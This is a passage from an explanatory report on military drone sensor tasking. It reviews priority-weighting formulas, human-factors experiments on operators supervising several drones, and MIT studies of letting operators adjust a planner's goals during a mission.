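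In another simulation, an aircraft's camera had to help protect an asset and catch a fugitive, with both goals counting equally. Using a plain sum, the software divided the camera's time between them, leaving a 0.48 chance of losing the asset and a 0.19 chance of catching the fugitive. When losses counted for more than gains, the software dropped the pursuit entirely, and the chance of losing the asset fell to 0.37. The result depends on the baseline used to define a loss. If the fugitive is an escaped prisoner, failing to catch him is a loss when measured against the day before the escape, but only a missed gain when measured against the day after. De Groot and colleagues do not claim that either formula is always right, and suggest showing the user several of the best plans with their likely outcomes.

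De Groot (2015), in *Mission-driven Resource Management for Reconfigurable Sensing Systems*, argues for replacing task priorities with the expected success of the mission. De Groot reports that this never does worse than traditional methods. However, the comparison measures expected mission success, which the new method maximises, so the method was very unlikely to do worse. The comparison also does not show that the estimates of success are accurate.

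Each approach supplies something the others lack, and a designer can combine them. Hintz (2018) proposes scoring a look by the chance of getting the information, the amount of information it would provide and its value to the mission, all divided by the time the look takes. Dividing by time can change which look goes first. With the first set of weights, the video drone's look at the bridge is worth 0.40 and its look at the convoy 0.14. If the bridge takes twenty minutes and the convoy five, the bridge scores 0.020 a minute and the convoy 0.028, so the drone looks at the convoy first.

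### Asking pilots what they need to know

All of these methods depend on somebody's judgment of what information is worth, and experts find it hard to express that judgment as a formula. Langheim and Benedikt Petermeier, a psychologist, tried to derive such a formula from fighter crews' answers to concrete questions. They studied a crewed aircraft and its radar, but turning an operator's needs into numbers is the same problem for a drone.

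In the first study, 13 pilots and weapon systems officers stated how accurate the radar's data had to be for each of nine tasks, such as assessing a threat or choosing a target. They gave two levels, the minimum they needed and the accuracy that would fully satisfy them. In a second study, 17 experienced operators spent a total of 51 hours looking at 24 air combat scenes containing 186 groups of aircraft, and recording which tasks each group called for and how urgent those tasks were.

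Langheim built the answers into a model that gives a score to a radar picture, meaning everything the radar has measured about a scene:

V = the sum, over all tasks, of (0.83N + 0.17W) × e^(aP)

N measures how fully the picture meets a task's minimum needs, and W measures how fully it meets the higher standard. Both run from 0 to 1. P is the task's priority, and a controls how steeply value rises with priority. Langheim set a so that a task with a priority of 100 counts 2.25 times as much as one with a priority of 75.

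To test the model, Petermeier showed pairs of simulated radar pictures to 21 people with air combat experience. Both pictures in a pair came from the same scene, but the radar had divided its power differently, so one might show a distant group more accurately and the other a near one. The participants chose the picture they preferred. They compared 201 pairs drawn from four scenes, and the model gave the higher score to the majority's choice in 93 percent of the pairs. It matched the majority on all 112 pairs where at least 18 of the 21 participants agreed.

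The 93 percent is a good result for a first attempt and much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. But Langheim chose the model's two adjustable settings using the same comparisons that produced this figure, so it does not show how well the model would do on new ones. The choice of settings made little difference, though. A related score, which gave more credit for matching clear preferences, never fell below 0.89 out of 1 across the whole range he tried.

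The model did well even at the start of the range, where a task's priority had no effect on its value. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how strongly priorities should count, which a planner choosing between the bridge and the convoy needs to know. One likely reason is that many pairs were easy, with one picture plainly better than the other. In about a fifth of the comparisons, participants did not open the detailed accuracy figures for any aircraft, and Langheim acknowledges that some may have relied on a coloured marker showing overall quality.

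The figure also measures agreement with a majority of pilots, who may be wrong. Nobody used the model to control a radar, or tested whether pilots fly or decide better with the pictures it ranks highly. The scenes covered one phase of one kind of air combat mission, and the participants came from the small community of German fighter crews and test pilots. The model relies on priorities supplied from outside, evaluates a single moment, and does not account for the resources needed to collect the data.

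For reconnaissance, the model's most serious gap is that it values only information about aircraft that are present. Langheim notes that learning a region is empty can be just as valuable. The battalion commander originally asked which crossing the enemy had left unguarded, and an image of a crossing with nobody at it would have been the best answer.

### Moving sensors and planning ahead

The basic formula scores each plan as if drones could move instantly between places. But a drone in transit may see nothing useful, and a sensor that returns to an old job may have to start again. Langheim describes a radar that pauses its tracking to take an image and then has to find the two aircraft it was following. Designers can allow for this by subtracting a switching penalty from the score of any plan that moves a sensor.

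In the river example, a switching cost of 0.05 means the video drone leaves the bridge for the convoy only when the bridge's weight falls below about 0.29, and returns only when the weight rises above 0.36. Between those values it stays where it is, so minor corrections to the weights no longer send it back and forth. The drawback is that two headquarters with identical priorities can have their drones in different places because the drones started in different places. If the switching cost is too high, the drone may also stay where it is when the commander's needs have really changed.

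Planning ahead can matter as much as the weights. Suppose the convoy will soon disappear into a wood, while the bridge can wait half an hour. With the first set of weights, a planner that considers only the next step sends the video drone to the bridge, scoring 0.40, and loses the convoy. A planner that considers the whole half hour sends the drone to the convoy first (0.14) and then to the bridge (0.40), for a total of 0.54.

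Brown tested how planning interacts with priorities by simulating drones that had to find and identify vehicles that might threaten important buildings in central Sydney. Brown ran each mission once with every building and vehicle type counting equally, and once with preferences an operator had entered beforehand. The tests compared planners that looked five seconds ahead, a planner that considered the whole map, and a system that assigned separate tasks to the drones.

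The first mission had five vehicles, one of them hostile. The operator's preferences did not change when the short-sighted planners found vehicles, because at that range two neighbouring streets have nearly the same value, however the operator rates buildings a kilometre away. The whole-map planner found one vehicle without the preferences and four with them, including the hostile one, after 75 seconds. The task-based system found all five without the preferences but only four with them, missing the hostile one.

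A second mission with ten vehicles showed smaller differences, and the whole-map planner found the hostile vehicle within six seconds either way. Two simulated missions are too few to rank the methods, but they show that correct weights can have no effect or worsen the results, depending on the planner. An operator who raises the weight of the eastern road and sees the drone stay put may wrongly conclude that the software compared the road with the bridge and rated the bridge higher.

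### Requirements that never reach the top

The software can leave out a low-weight requirement every time it repeats the calculation. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best plan leaves out the convoy at midnight and, if nothing changes, again at one o'clock and at two. The low weight was supposed to make sensors check the convoy less often, but with this formula they never check it, so they cannot produce the report that would raise its weight.

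Uncertainty-based scoring gives neglected areas some protection, because uncertainty about an area grows while no sensor is observing it, slowly making it worth a visit. But the growth may be too slow to help. In Brown's simulations, the drones could see only a small part of the city at once, and the uncertainty about undiscovered vehicles stayed nearly constant.

Designers can also make the weight itself rise with time. Suppose the software adds 0.05 to the convoy's weight for every ten minutes it goes unobserved. After fifty minutes, the weight has reached 0.45, and the best plan now sends the video drone to the convoy and the radar drone to the bridge, scoring 0.615 against 0.610 for the old plan. This leaves the artillery without a drone although its weight hasn't changed, which someone who checked only whether the convoy was being observed would miss.

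A firmer remedy is to set limits separately from the weighted sum, much as Flanagan and colleagues suggest building constraints into their conditional plans to balance the use of sensors. A rule might require sensors to look at every place at least once an hour, or limit how many can watch the same target. The software then considers only plans that obey the rule. Such limits can lower the best possible score, which designers accept because they don't completely trust the weights.

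### Language models and learned priorities

With newer systems, staff may not have to type in weights. Langheim suggests reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and reward, as a faster way to refine a model of what pilots value. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, could start from the commander's own words.

Researchers are already connecting large language models to drones. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) categorises the published uses, which include path planning and task parsing (turning an instruction into tasks for the aircraft). It finds that many studies concentrate on one model or one case. *LLM-Enabled In-Context Learning for Data Collection Scheduling in UAV-assisted Sensor Networks* (2025) uses a language model to schedule a drone's collection of data from a network of sensors. With in-context learning,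 the model works from instructions and examples in its prompt, without further training, so an operator could change a priority by editing a sentence in the prompt.

A drone can also carry the model itself, which matters when an enemy is jamming its link. Zhao and Lin (2025), in *General-Purpose Aerial Intelligent Agents Empowered by Large Language Models*, ran a model with 14 billion parameters on a prototype drone. It produced five to six tokens, or fragments of words, per second and used up to 220 watts. At that speed a plan of 100 tokens takes nearly 20 seconds, so separate, faster software handled obstacle avoidance and the details of flight. Hardware and models have improved since then, but this division makes sense at any speed because avoiding an obstacle is more urgent than choosing a new task. The preliminary tests covered jobs such as monitoring sugarcane and inspecting power lines,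 where nobody was competing for the aircraft.

A language model might be most useful to a collection manager for translating stated priorities into weights. It could read "I'm now more worried about the reserves than the bridge", propose new weights, and leave a conventional planner to compare the assignments. Staff could inspect the weights before any drone moved, which would be harder if the model chose the assignments directly. But the model would still have to guess the exact weights, as a staff officer would. The sentence fits a bridge weight of 0.34 or 0.32 equally well, yet the planner would send the video drone to the bridge at 0.34 and to the convoy at 0.32.

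## How well do people divide their attention among many sensor feeds?

Planning software can send a drone to a convoy, but the commander learns nothing until somebody notices the convoy on a screen. An operator with four feeds has to choose which one to watch, and may miss what appears on the other three. Much of the detailed evidence on this problem dates from 2003 to 2010. It is still a good guide to the limits of human sight and attention, but a weaker one to how many vehicles one person can supervise, because that also depends on the automation.

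### Searching several videos at once

*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes four experiments on this question that the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran between 2006 and 2009. In one, 24 staff from an air base searched one-minute clips that a small drone had filmed from 150 feet. They watched one, two or four clips at a time and clicked on any target they saw. They found about 75 percent of the targets however many clips they watched, but the average number of false alarms rose from 1.4 with one clip to 2.2 with two and 4.8 with four. The rate per clip hardly changed, so the increase came from the extra footage rather than from carelessness. Even so, whoever checks the reports would have over three times as many false ones to reject with four clips as with one.

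The researchers suspected that short clips with few targets had made the search too easy, so they next gave 18 people five-minute simulated videos of city streets, each showing 250 parked vehicles. Ten were targets, which looked like the others except for an open tailgate. People found 97.5 percent of the targets with one video, 96 percent with two and 91 percent with four. Their workload ratings, on a standard scale from 0 to 100, rose from 11 to 23 to 56.

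The share of targets missed nearly quadrupled, but four videos also contained four times as many targets. On average, people watching four videos found about 36 of 40 targets, while those watching one found nearly all of their 10. Giving an operator more feeds can increase both the number of targets found and the number missed. That trade-off may be acceptable when counting parked vehicles but unacceptable when a single missed gun could stop a river crossing.

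Targets were harder to find in real footage. Sixteen people who searched five-minute drone videos found 78 percent of the targets with one video and 68 percent with four, although some of that gap may come from differences in the footage. The targets stayed on screen for an average of only 2.6 seconds, so a person could miss one completely by glancing at another feed. Time on screen predicted detection far better than target size did. Carretta and colleagues cite earlier work in which people almost never found a target visible for less than 0.8 seconds, but their chances rose steeply as that time approached three seconds.

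The remaining experiment concerned weapons that search for targets, and its 12 participants worked from still images. Planning an attack by hand took 39 seconds with four weapons and 105 seconds with sixteen. Software that coordinated the weapons cut those times to 22 and 70 seconds. The software made planning faster for every number of weapons tested, but planning still took about three times as long with sixteen weapons as with four.

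### Flying two drones

Operators often have to fly the drones as well as watch the video. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) tested student pilots on simulated missions with one drone and with two. (The abstract gives 24 pilots, but the methods and statistics indicate 36.) The pilots had to fly to ten assigned targets and answer questions about them, look for camouflaged bunkers along the way, and watch four gauges for system failures.

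One group had only visual displays, another heard its instructions and an alarm for each failure, and a third had an autopilot. The table shows how each group did with one drone and then with two.

| | Visual displays only | Sound cues | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
| System failures detected | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Seconds to detect a failure | 7.2 → 10.9 | 3.6 → 3.9 | 8.3 → 11.2 |
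| Accuracy of reports on assigned targets | 86% → 92% | 86% → 78% | 89% → 88% |

The second drone had no statistically significant effect on navigation or on reports about assigned targets. Pilots prioritised their assigned tasks and found fewer of the hidden bunkers, whose locations they did not know in advance. A commander who relies on drones to discover the unexpected would see performance decline in that task first.

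Sound helped because a pilot can hear an alarm while looking at something else. With alarms, pilots noticed failures almost as quickly on two drones as on one. Sound did not improve the search for bunkers, which pilots still had to see. The autopilot improved the search partly by keeping the drone on a straight course, so that more bunkers passed under the camera. Pilots also found a larger share of the bunkers that appeared on screen. With two drones, they found 79 percent of these with the autopilot and 52 percent with visual displays alone.

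Wickens and colleagues also looked at moments when both drones needed attention. Pilots generally took longer to finish the two overlapping jobs than they would have taken to do one after the other. The researchers attributed this to switching, because pilots had to find their place each time they returned to a job. The delay was greatest for the group with only visual displays. An operator with more vehicles has more occasions to switch, so the total time lost can grow even if each switch takes no longer.

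The opposite mistake is to concentrate on one job and ignore everything else, which psychologists call cognitive tunnelling. In an earlier experiment on the same simulator, alarms did not help pilots who were busy inspecting a target. In the 2003 experiment, which offered small cash prizes, pilots responded to alarms about equally well whatever else they were doing. Tunnelling may therefore depend partly on what pilots choose to prioritise, though the evidence comes from comparing two separate experiments.

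### Waiting for a busy operator

A drone that needs help while its operator is busy has to wait. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) explains that the number of robots one person can handle depends on how long each can work alone compared with how long the operator takes to attend to it. Researchers use these times to estimate "fan-out", the largest number of drones one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026) also describes this measure.

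Suppose a drone can work alone for two minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it works, the operator has time to attend to four others, so one operator can handle five drones. Adding a sixth would leave every drone idle for 30 seconds in each round. If the operator also needs ten seconds to get oriented after each switch, only three drones can work without waiting.

This calculation assumes that operators use their time well. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) tested that assumption in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*. Sixteen people supervised two, four, six or eight simulated robots that had eight minutes to collect objects from a building. The operators chose each robot's destination and corrected its route. When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a task that stood in for searching drone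 imagery. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

Scores were highest with four to six robots, and the number of lost robots kept rising as teams grew. People with eight robots could have left two outside and matched the scores of people with six, but only three did so. The others tended to send in more robots than they could manage, then spent the last minute trying to get them out. Part of the limit came from how people divided their attention, and better advice might correct that.

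### Computing where an operator should look

Crandall and colleagues built a model to provide that advice. It had four parts:

- how a robot's situation changes while the operator works with it, including how long that takes
- how its situation changes while the operator neglects it
- how long the operator takes to decide which robot to help next
- which robot the operator chooses.

They took the first three from people's behaviour with eight robots, then simulated missions with different rules for choosing the next robot. Each rule ranked robots by condition, such as needing a destination or a new route, and the ranking could change every minute. There were about 110 billion possible rules, too many to check one by one, so a search program repeatedly altered and combined the most successful ones.

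The best rule it found gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes and had operators spend less time on rerouting in the second to fifth minutes. The model predicted that people who followed the rule would score nearly three points more, by collecting at least one extra object and losing fewer than half as many robots.

Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three modes. In manual mode, they chose each robot themselves. In guided mode, a form of management by consent, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, but participants could choose any robot. In automatic mode, they pressed "Next" and the software chose the robot. Automatic mode had the lowest average score, but the differences among the three modes were not statistically significant.

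The model's predictions had failed partly because the laboratory upgraded a computer after the first study, which made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. The average map search fell from 20 seconds to 15, so the model was out of date before anyone used its recommendations. Even after the researchers corrected for this, the model overestimated how many objects would be collected and predicted fewer than half of the robot losses that occurred.

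The other reason was that the advice changed how people worked. In automatic mode, they spent 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than in manual mode. They had not chosen the robot, so they sometimes had to work out what it was doing and why it needed them. The model had assumed that changing the order of the robots would not affect these times. When the researchers entered the actual times, the predictions matched the results, but they could get those times only by running the experiment they wanted to predict.

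Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators' choices rather than dictate them, because a person can ignore advice that no longer fits the situation. Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least. Some said the highlights had drawn their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. But participants rated their workload lowest in automatic mode, and three-quarters thought the recommendations were not ideal or important. Their choices matched the recommendations about 60 percent of the time in guided mode and 50 percent in manual mode, which did not show the recommendations.

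Guidance did not measurably improve scores, so the case for it rests on people's preferences and on the model's failure. The game also involved little conflict between priorities. When the researchers changed the value of an object relative to a robot, the model produced no better rule than the original. At the river crossing, where priorities conflict, advice on where to look would have to change as the priorities change.

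More recent work gives stronger support for optional advice. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) tested software that advised one operator whose simulated drones were searching for missing people. They recorded a few human operators, generated many variations of those sessions, and trained a model to estimate the long-term effect of each possible action. The software showed the highest-ranked actions, which the operator could accept or ignore, and performance improved significantly.

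Their method also estimates how long each action takes a given operator, whereas Crandall and colleagues used average times from an earlier group. Its advice could therefore fit individuals better, but the method would still need new recordings if the advice changed how people worked.

### What a cue gains and what it costs

Cueing marks where to look, for example with a box around an object, a blinking light or a sound. Carretta and colleagues tested boxes in their simulated street videos, with six people in each group. The better version of the software marked nine of the ten targets and two vehicles that were not targets, while the poorer version marked six targets and five other vehicles. With either version, people found about 95 percent of the targets, the same as people who saw no boxes.

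The researchers gave two explanations: people were already finding nearly every target, and a box on a screen helps only someone looking at that screen. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) addressed the second problem in *Eyes on the Mission* by tracking people's eyes. Twenty-five students, most of them in officer training, acted as mission commanders for three drones protecting a convoy. If something important changed and the student did not look at it within three seconds, the display showed a message, changed colour or blinked. The students performed significantly better with these cues, even though 88 percent did not notice them.

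The software added little clutter because it gave no cue when someone was already looking in the right place. But it cued only events that a computer can recognise reliably, such as the loss of a drone or a broken communications link, whereas software that searches video has to estimate which objects matter.

A false mark takes attention away from other feeds. Even the better software in the street experiment made two false marks for every nine correct ones, in videos with ten targets each. If only one of the 250 vehicles had been a target, the same error rates would have produced more than two false marks for every correct one. Military searches are often closer to that case, with few targets and a lot of ordinary traffic.

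Barr and colleagues tried to limit the demands on the operator's attention by letting the operator set two confidence thresholds for detecting people. When a detection scored above the higher threshold, the drone stopped and waited for the operator to check. When it scored between the two, the drone took another look by itself, and the alert expired if the operator had no time for it. This saves attention, but the operator gets no alert about a person who scores below both thresholds.

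Cues can also distract people from something more important that has no cue. In an early version of the same system, drone alerts and advice appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt under pressure to answer the many alerts and often missed important advice, so the researchers combined them in one colour-coded list. At the river, an operator working through alerts about parked vehicles could miss a convoy that had no alert.

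The street experiment is somewhat reassuring because people with the poorer software still found most of the targets it failed to mark. But they knew exactly what kind of vehicle to look for. Every target also counted equally, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice an unmarked object that mattered more than the marked ones.

Carretta and colleagues also cite two 1990s studies of infrared and radar images in which cues made people more confident but no more accurate. Jei and colleagues cite experiments in which people misunderstood vibrating cues, and others in which very conspicuous visual cues annoyed people or made them perform worse.

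### Long, quiet missions

Operators can also have too little to do. Hart (2010) studied this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, with only one new target becoming available each hour. The mission required them to act less than 2 percent of the time, but they were busy 11 percent of the time, mostly ordering extra searches and asking for new plans.

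Participants could also read, eat, talk and use the internet. Video recordings showed that they gave the display their full attention for 34 percent of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22 percent, and did not watch it for the remaining 44 percent. Full attention fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

Performance did not always fall when attention did. The best performer was fully attentive for 75 percent of the mission, but two of the top eight were distracted for about 70 percent of it. The runner-up spent much of the session in a political argument, turning back to the screen about 42 times an hour. Regular checks worked because targets remained available until somebody found them. They would have been much less useful for finding the targets in the Air Force videos, which vanished after a few seconds.

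People who created extra work for themselves by interacting more with the system found targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less consistently because these operators kept interrupting the software. A bored operator may therefore disrupt a plan that was working well.

In a follow-up at MIT, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested whether chimes could bring back wandering attention (*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*). Nine people each completed two four-hour sessions, one with chimes on a fixed timetable and one without. The chimes did not improve average performance, and some people found them confusing when they were already watching the screen. This group was unusually attentive, distracted only 12 percent of the time, so the chimes had little to correct.

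The researchers saw promise in the results of the most distracted participant, whose attention rose and fell with the chimes and who beat the group's average in the session that used them. But he scored higher in his later session, which had no chimes. One person's results cannot show whether the chimes help, especially since he had more practice by the later session.

An operator's boredom depends on how often the vehicles need attention, so it does not necessarily grow with the number of vehicles. Four highly automated drones may need less attention than one that a pilot flies by hand. This makes it hard to choose the right number for a whole mission, because an operator with too little to do at midnight may have several drones that need attention at once a few hours later.

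### Have the limits moved?

Recent experiments still find that pilots have difficulty with small numbers of drones. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) had five military helicopter pilots assign tasks to two to seven simulated drones. The researchers periodically asked a pilot to look at a particular drone and measured how long the pilot's eyes took to find it. The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four and 0.67 with seven.

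The researchers had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones, but concluded that awareness began to suffer beyond two. The evidence for this limit is weak, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the times did not rise steadily. The pilots also started with few drones and received more as they went along, so the effect of adding drones is hard to separate from the effect of practice. Barr and colleagues cite another study in which operators worked well with two drones when each needed a lot of control, but even experienced operators struggled with three in complex settings.

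At the other extreme, *GURU* (2026) describes field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. Workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. One person cannot steer 100 robots or watch 100 videos at once, so the robots had to operate mostly on their own.

Researchers have also begun to study people who watch a group of drones as a whole. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watch coloured symbols move across a map for seven seconds and name the colour of one that disappears. This task tests whether people can keep track of a swarm, which is a different skill from recognising a vehicle in a video.

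Since 2003, automation has let one person supervise more vehicles by reducing how often each needs help, but there is little sign that people can examine more images at once. If ten of 100 robots report a suspected target at the same time, a person still has to look at ten images. If each takes 15 seconds, the time Crandall's participants took to search a map, the person would not reach the last image for more than two minutes.

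## Does it help to let operators change the priorities during a mission?

Operators with several vehicles rely on planning software to decide where the sensors go, and the software keeps using its old priority weights after the commander's needs have changed. Designers could let the operator change the weights during the mission. That might keep the vehicles working on what the commander needs, or it might give a busy operator another task.

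A team at MIT took up the idea after an experiment in which planning software frustrated about 35 percent of the participants. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". The team then ran the most direct test of adjustable priorities, which Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe in a 2012 journal article, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Clare's 2010 master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, gives fuller results of the same experiment.

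### Four vehicles and changing orders

Thirty students and researchers each supervised four simulated vehicles: two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. Ten moving targets, either tanks or boats, were hidden on the map. When a vehicle found a target, the operator labelled it friendly, hostile or unknown and gave it a priority. The vehicles then tracked it, and the armed drone could attack hostile targets if the operator approved.

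Operators created tasks, such as searching part of the map, but could not send a particular vehicle anywhere. The vehicles' software divided the tasks by auction, with each vehicle bidding the amount a task would add to its own plan's score. When the planner found a plan that scored at least 5 percent better than the current one, a button flashed and an alert sounded. The operator could accept the plan, reject it, or ask for a version that included a particular task, so this was management by consent. But the alerts depended on the score, so a planner with outdated weights would recommend the wrong plans.

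Clare and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of ten:

- The fixed-goals group used the planner's original formula, which rewarded assigning as many tasks as possible, especially important ones, and reaching them quickly.
- The one-goal group could choose one of five goals at a time: covering unsearched ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets, or saving fuel.
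- The any-combination group could tick as many of the five goals as they liked.

Ticking a goal raised its weight from 0.05 to 1.0. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when unticked so that the planner would not propose attacks. The team used tick boxes instead of a sliding scale because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

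A single checkbox could greatly change how the vehicles behaved. When the operator selected only coverage, the vehicles did not act on the operator's search tasks and stopped actively tracking targets they had already found.

Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders were always to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes:

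| Minutes | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much ground as possible to find new targets. Tracking is a low priority. Destroy nothing. |
| 5–10 | Search the southeast and southwest. Second priority: track known targets. Destroy nothing. |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely. Second priority: save fuel. Third priority: destroy hostile targets. |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

Neither set of controls could express all of these orders. At ten minutes, someone in the any-combination group could tick three goals, which gave them equal weight, or tick only the most important one. Someone in the one-goal group had to ignore the lesser goals or keep switching between goals.

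### Better awareness, but similar performance

The table gives average results for the mission with changing orders.

| | Fixed goals | One goal | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Time that targets were tracked | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| Targets found in the first five minutes | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 70% | 85% | 95% |
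| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Own performance, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| People who attacked during the ban | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly among the groups. The any-combination group had better situation awareness than the fixed-goals group, as measured by the questions and the relabelling. However, each person answered only two questions in this mission, so the scores of 95 and 70 percent represent 19 and 14 correct answers out of 20.

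People limited to one goal changed it an average of 28.3 times per mission, while those who could combine goals made 12.4 changes. The extra changes did not noticeably increase the time spent replanning or how busy people said they were. Choosing one goal helped when the orders had one main aim. In the first five minutes, when the orders were to find new targets, the one-goal group found about one more target than either of the other groups.

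The one-goal group also included the only three people who broke the rules of engagement, by destroying a target while attacks were forbidden. The planner proposed attacks only when an operator had made them the goal, so these three had presumably done so while switching between goals and then approved the attack. Clare and colleagues think the frequent changes made such mistakes more likely, but the thesis also lists inexperience, insufficient training and poor design as possible causes. The clustering could also be due to chance, since three rule-breakers spread at random over three groups of ten would all end up in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

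Nobody in the fixed-goals group broke the ban, even though they had no way to tell the planner about it. The software kept prompting them to approve attacks, and they kept refusing. But the button for refusing also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten people pressed it at least once, and many never restored the label, so Clare excluded this group when comparing the number of targets destroyed in that mission.

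The fault may have affected other results too. About four minutes into the mission, the fixed-goals group took 22 seconds to answer a question, while the other groups took about 9. That was during the ban, when only this group had unwanted attacks to refuse. The fault cannot explain all the differences between the groups, because the fixed-goals group also relabelled fewer targets correctly in the mission without a ban.

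### Were the adjustable goals responsible?

Clare ran about 36 statistical tests, enough for one or two to show a difference by chance. After a strict correction for this, the gains in awareness were no longer significant. The difference in the number of changes remained significant, as did the any-combination group's higher ratings of its own performance and confidence compared with the fixed-goals group. The evidence that flexible controls made people feel more capable is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved awareness.

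It is also unclear why people found more targets when their orders changed, 90 percent on average compared with 81 percent when the orders stayed the same. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the new orders gave people better guidance or just reminded them of their goals. The fixed-goals group improved most, from 72 to 90 percent. Its members could create search tasks and alter plans but could not change any weights, so the orders themselves probably account for much of the improvement. If reminders are enough, repeating the current priorities every few minutes would be simpler than building a new interface.

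The groups also used different formulas. The fixed-goals group had the planner's original one, while the others had a new formula built from five goals that the team had chosen to match its measures of performance. No group used the new formula with weights that an expert had set in advance, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of choosing the goals from the benefit of having better ones. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have set the weights better than the original designers did.

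With ten people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a real benefit. In the mission with unchanging orders, the fixed-goals group found 72 percent of the targets, the one-goal group found 87 percent, and the any-combination group found 84 percent, but the overall difference among the groups was not statistically significant.

The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, and only one had served in the military. An earlier experiment on the same system found that military experience made no difference to performance, which is some evidence that students can use the controls as well as people with military experience. It is weaker evidence that they would interpret a commander's orders as well, and this experiment hardly tested that because the orders used almost the same words as the goals on the screen. For example, an operator told to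 cover more ground could tick "area coverage".

If a commander at the river starts worrying about enemy reserves, the operator has a harder problem, because the five goals describe kinds of work rather than places. Ticking "target tracking" would favour every known target, including any parked vehicles the operator had labelled, but it would not help find a convoy that no sensor had seen.

The simulated sensors also never missed a target in view or reported one that was not there. With real sensors, giving more weight to tracking would send vehicles after false detections as well as real targets, and the operator would have to judge whether the new priority was worth the wasted flights.

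Among the 20 people who could adjust the goals, those who made more changes in total tended to search more ground, but those who made more changes each time they opened the planning screen tended to search less. Clare suggests that people who made fewer changes per visit had more time to watch the map. These are only correlations, and better operators may simply have used the controls differently.

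### When the operator and the formula want different things

Clare describes an earlier study by Forest and colleagues that shows how hard it can be to judge whether a person has improved a plan. Six people used software to plan a mission for several drones against targets with known values and risks. Some interfaces had sliders for weighting target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise time.

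By those two measures, the interface without adjustable weights produced the best plans. Yet participants rated the interface with the most control highest. They found adjusting the weights intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more.

Participants explained afterwards that they had also considered other factors and set their own limits on risk. A plan that avoided a dangerous target could therefore score worse even though it did what the participant intended. Whether that was good judgment or a failure to follow instructions depends on what the commander wanted, which the score did not measure. The operator's change was an improvement if the commander cared about losing drones but had forgotten to say so, but if the commander had already accepted the risk, the operator was replacing the commander's priorities with their own.

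The study provides little evidence about urgent changes because the participants were planning before the mission, each software search took 20 to 30 seconds, and the whole process could take up to 15 minutes. It had only six participants, so even the ranking of the interfaces is uncertain.

People may also find it hard to steer a planner they do not understand. In an MIT thesis on planning routes for military aircraft, Thomer (2007) tested controls and displays designed to help users judge how far to trust an algorithm. The design affected users' trust and the algorithm's performance, but it affected the quality of the final plans only in some cases. Users still needed more information about how the algorithm reached its answers. In the later experiment, a participant who could combine goals freely wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." All three groups were about equally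 satisfied with the planner's proposals.

### Adding tasks instead of changing weights

Operators can guide a planner without changing its weights. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested the same MIT system and found that human guidance improved its performance by up to 50 percent. The planner worked out search routes only four waypoints ahead, so it could overlook distant areas. Operators could correct this by creating search tasks there. Their help made no significant difference to jobs that needed fast, exact calculation.

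This may partly explain why adjustable weights did not improve overall performance. Everyone in that experiment, including the fixed-goals group, could create search tasks. An operator at the river could likewise request a search of the eastern road without working out how much more the road matters than the bridge. But the planner would still have to decide whether to assign a vehicle to the new task, and with the wrong weights it might not.

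The team also tested its approach outdoors. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) discusses the objective-function experiment and flight tests of a system in which people and software share the scheduling. *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) describes 14 trials in which three four-rotor drones and one fixed-wing drone supported a resupply mission by a cargo drone. Thirteen trials met their objectives, and the system coped with common faults, mainly because it monitored the vehicles' condition.

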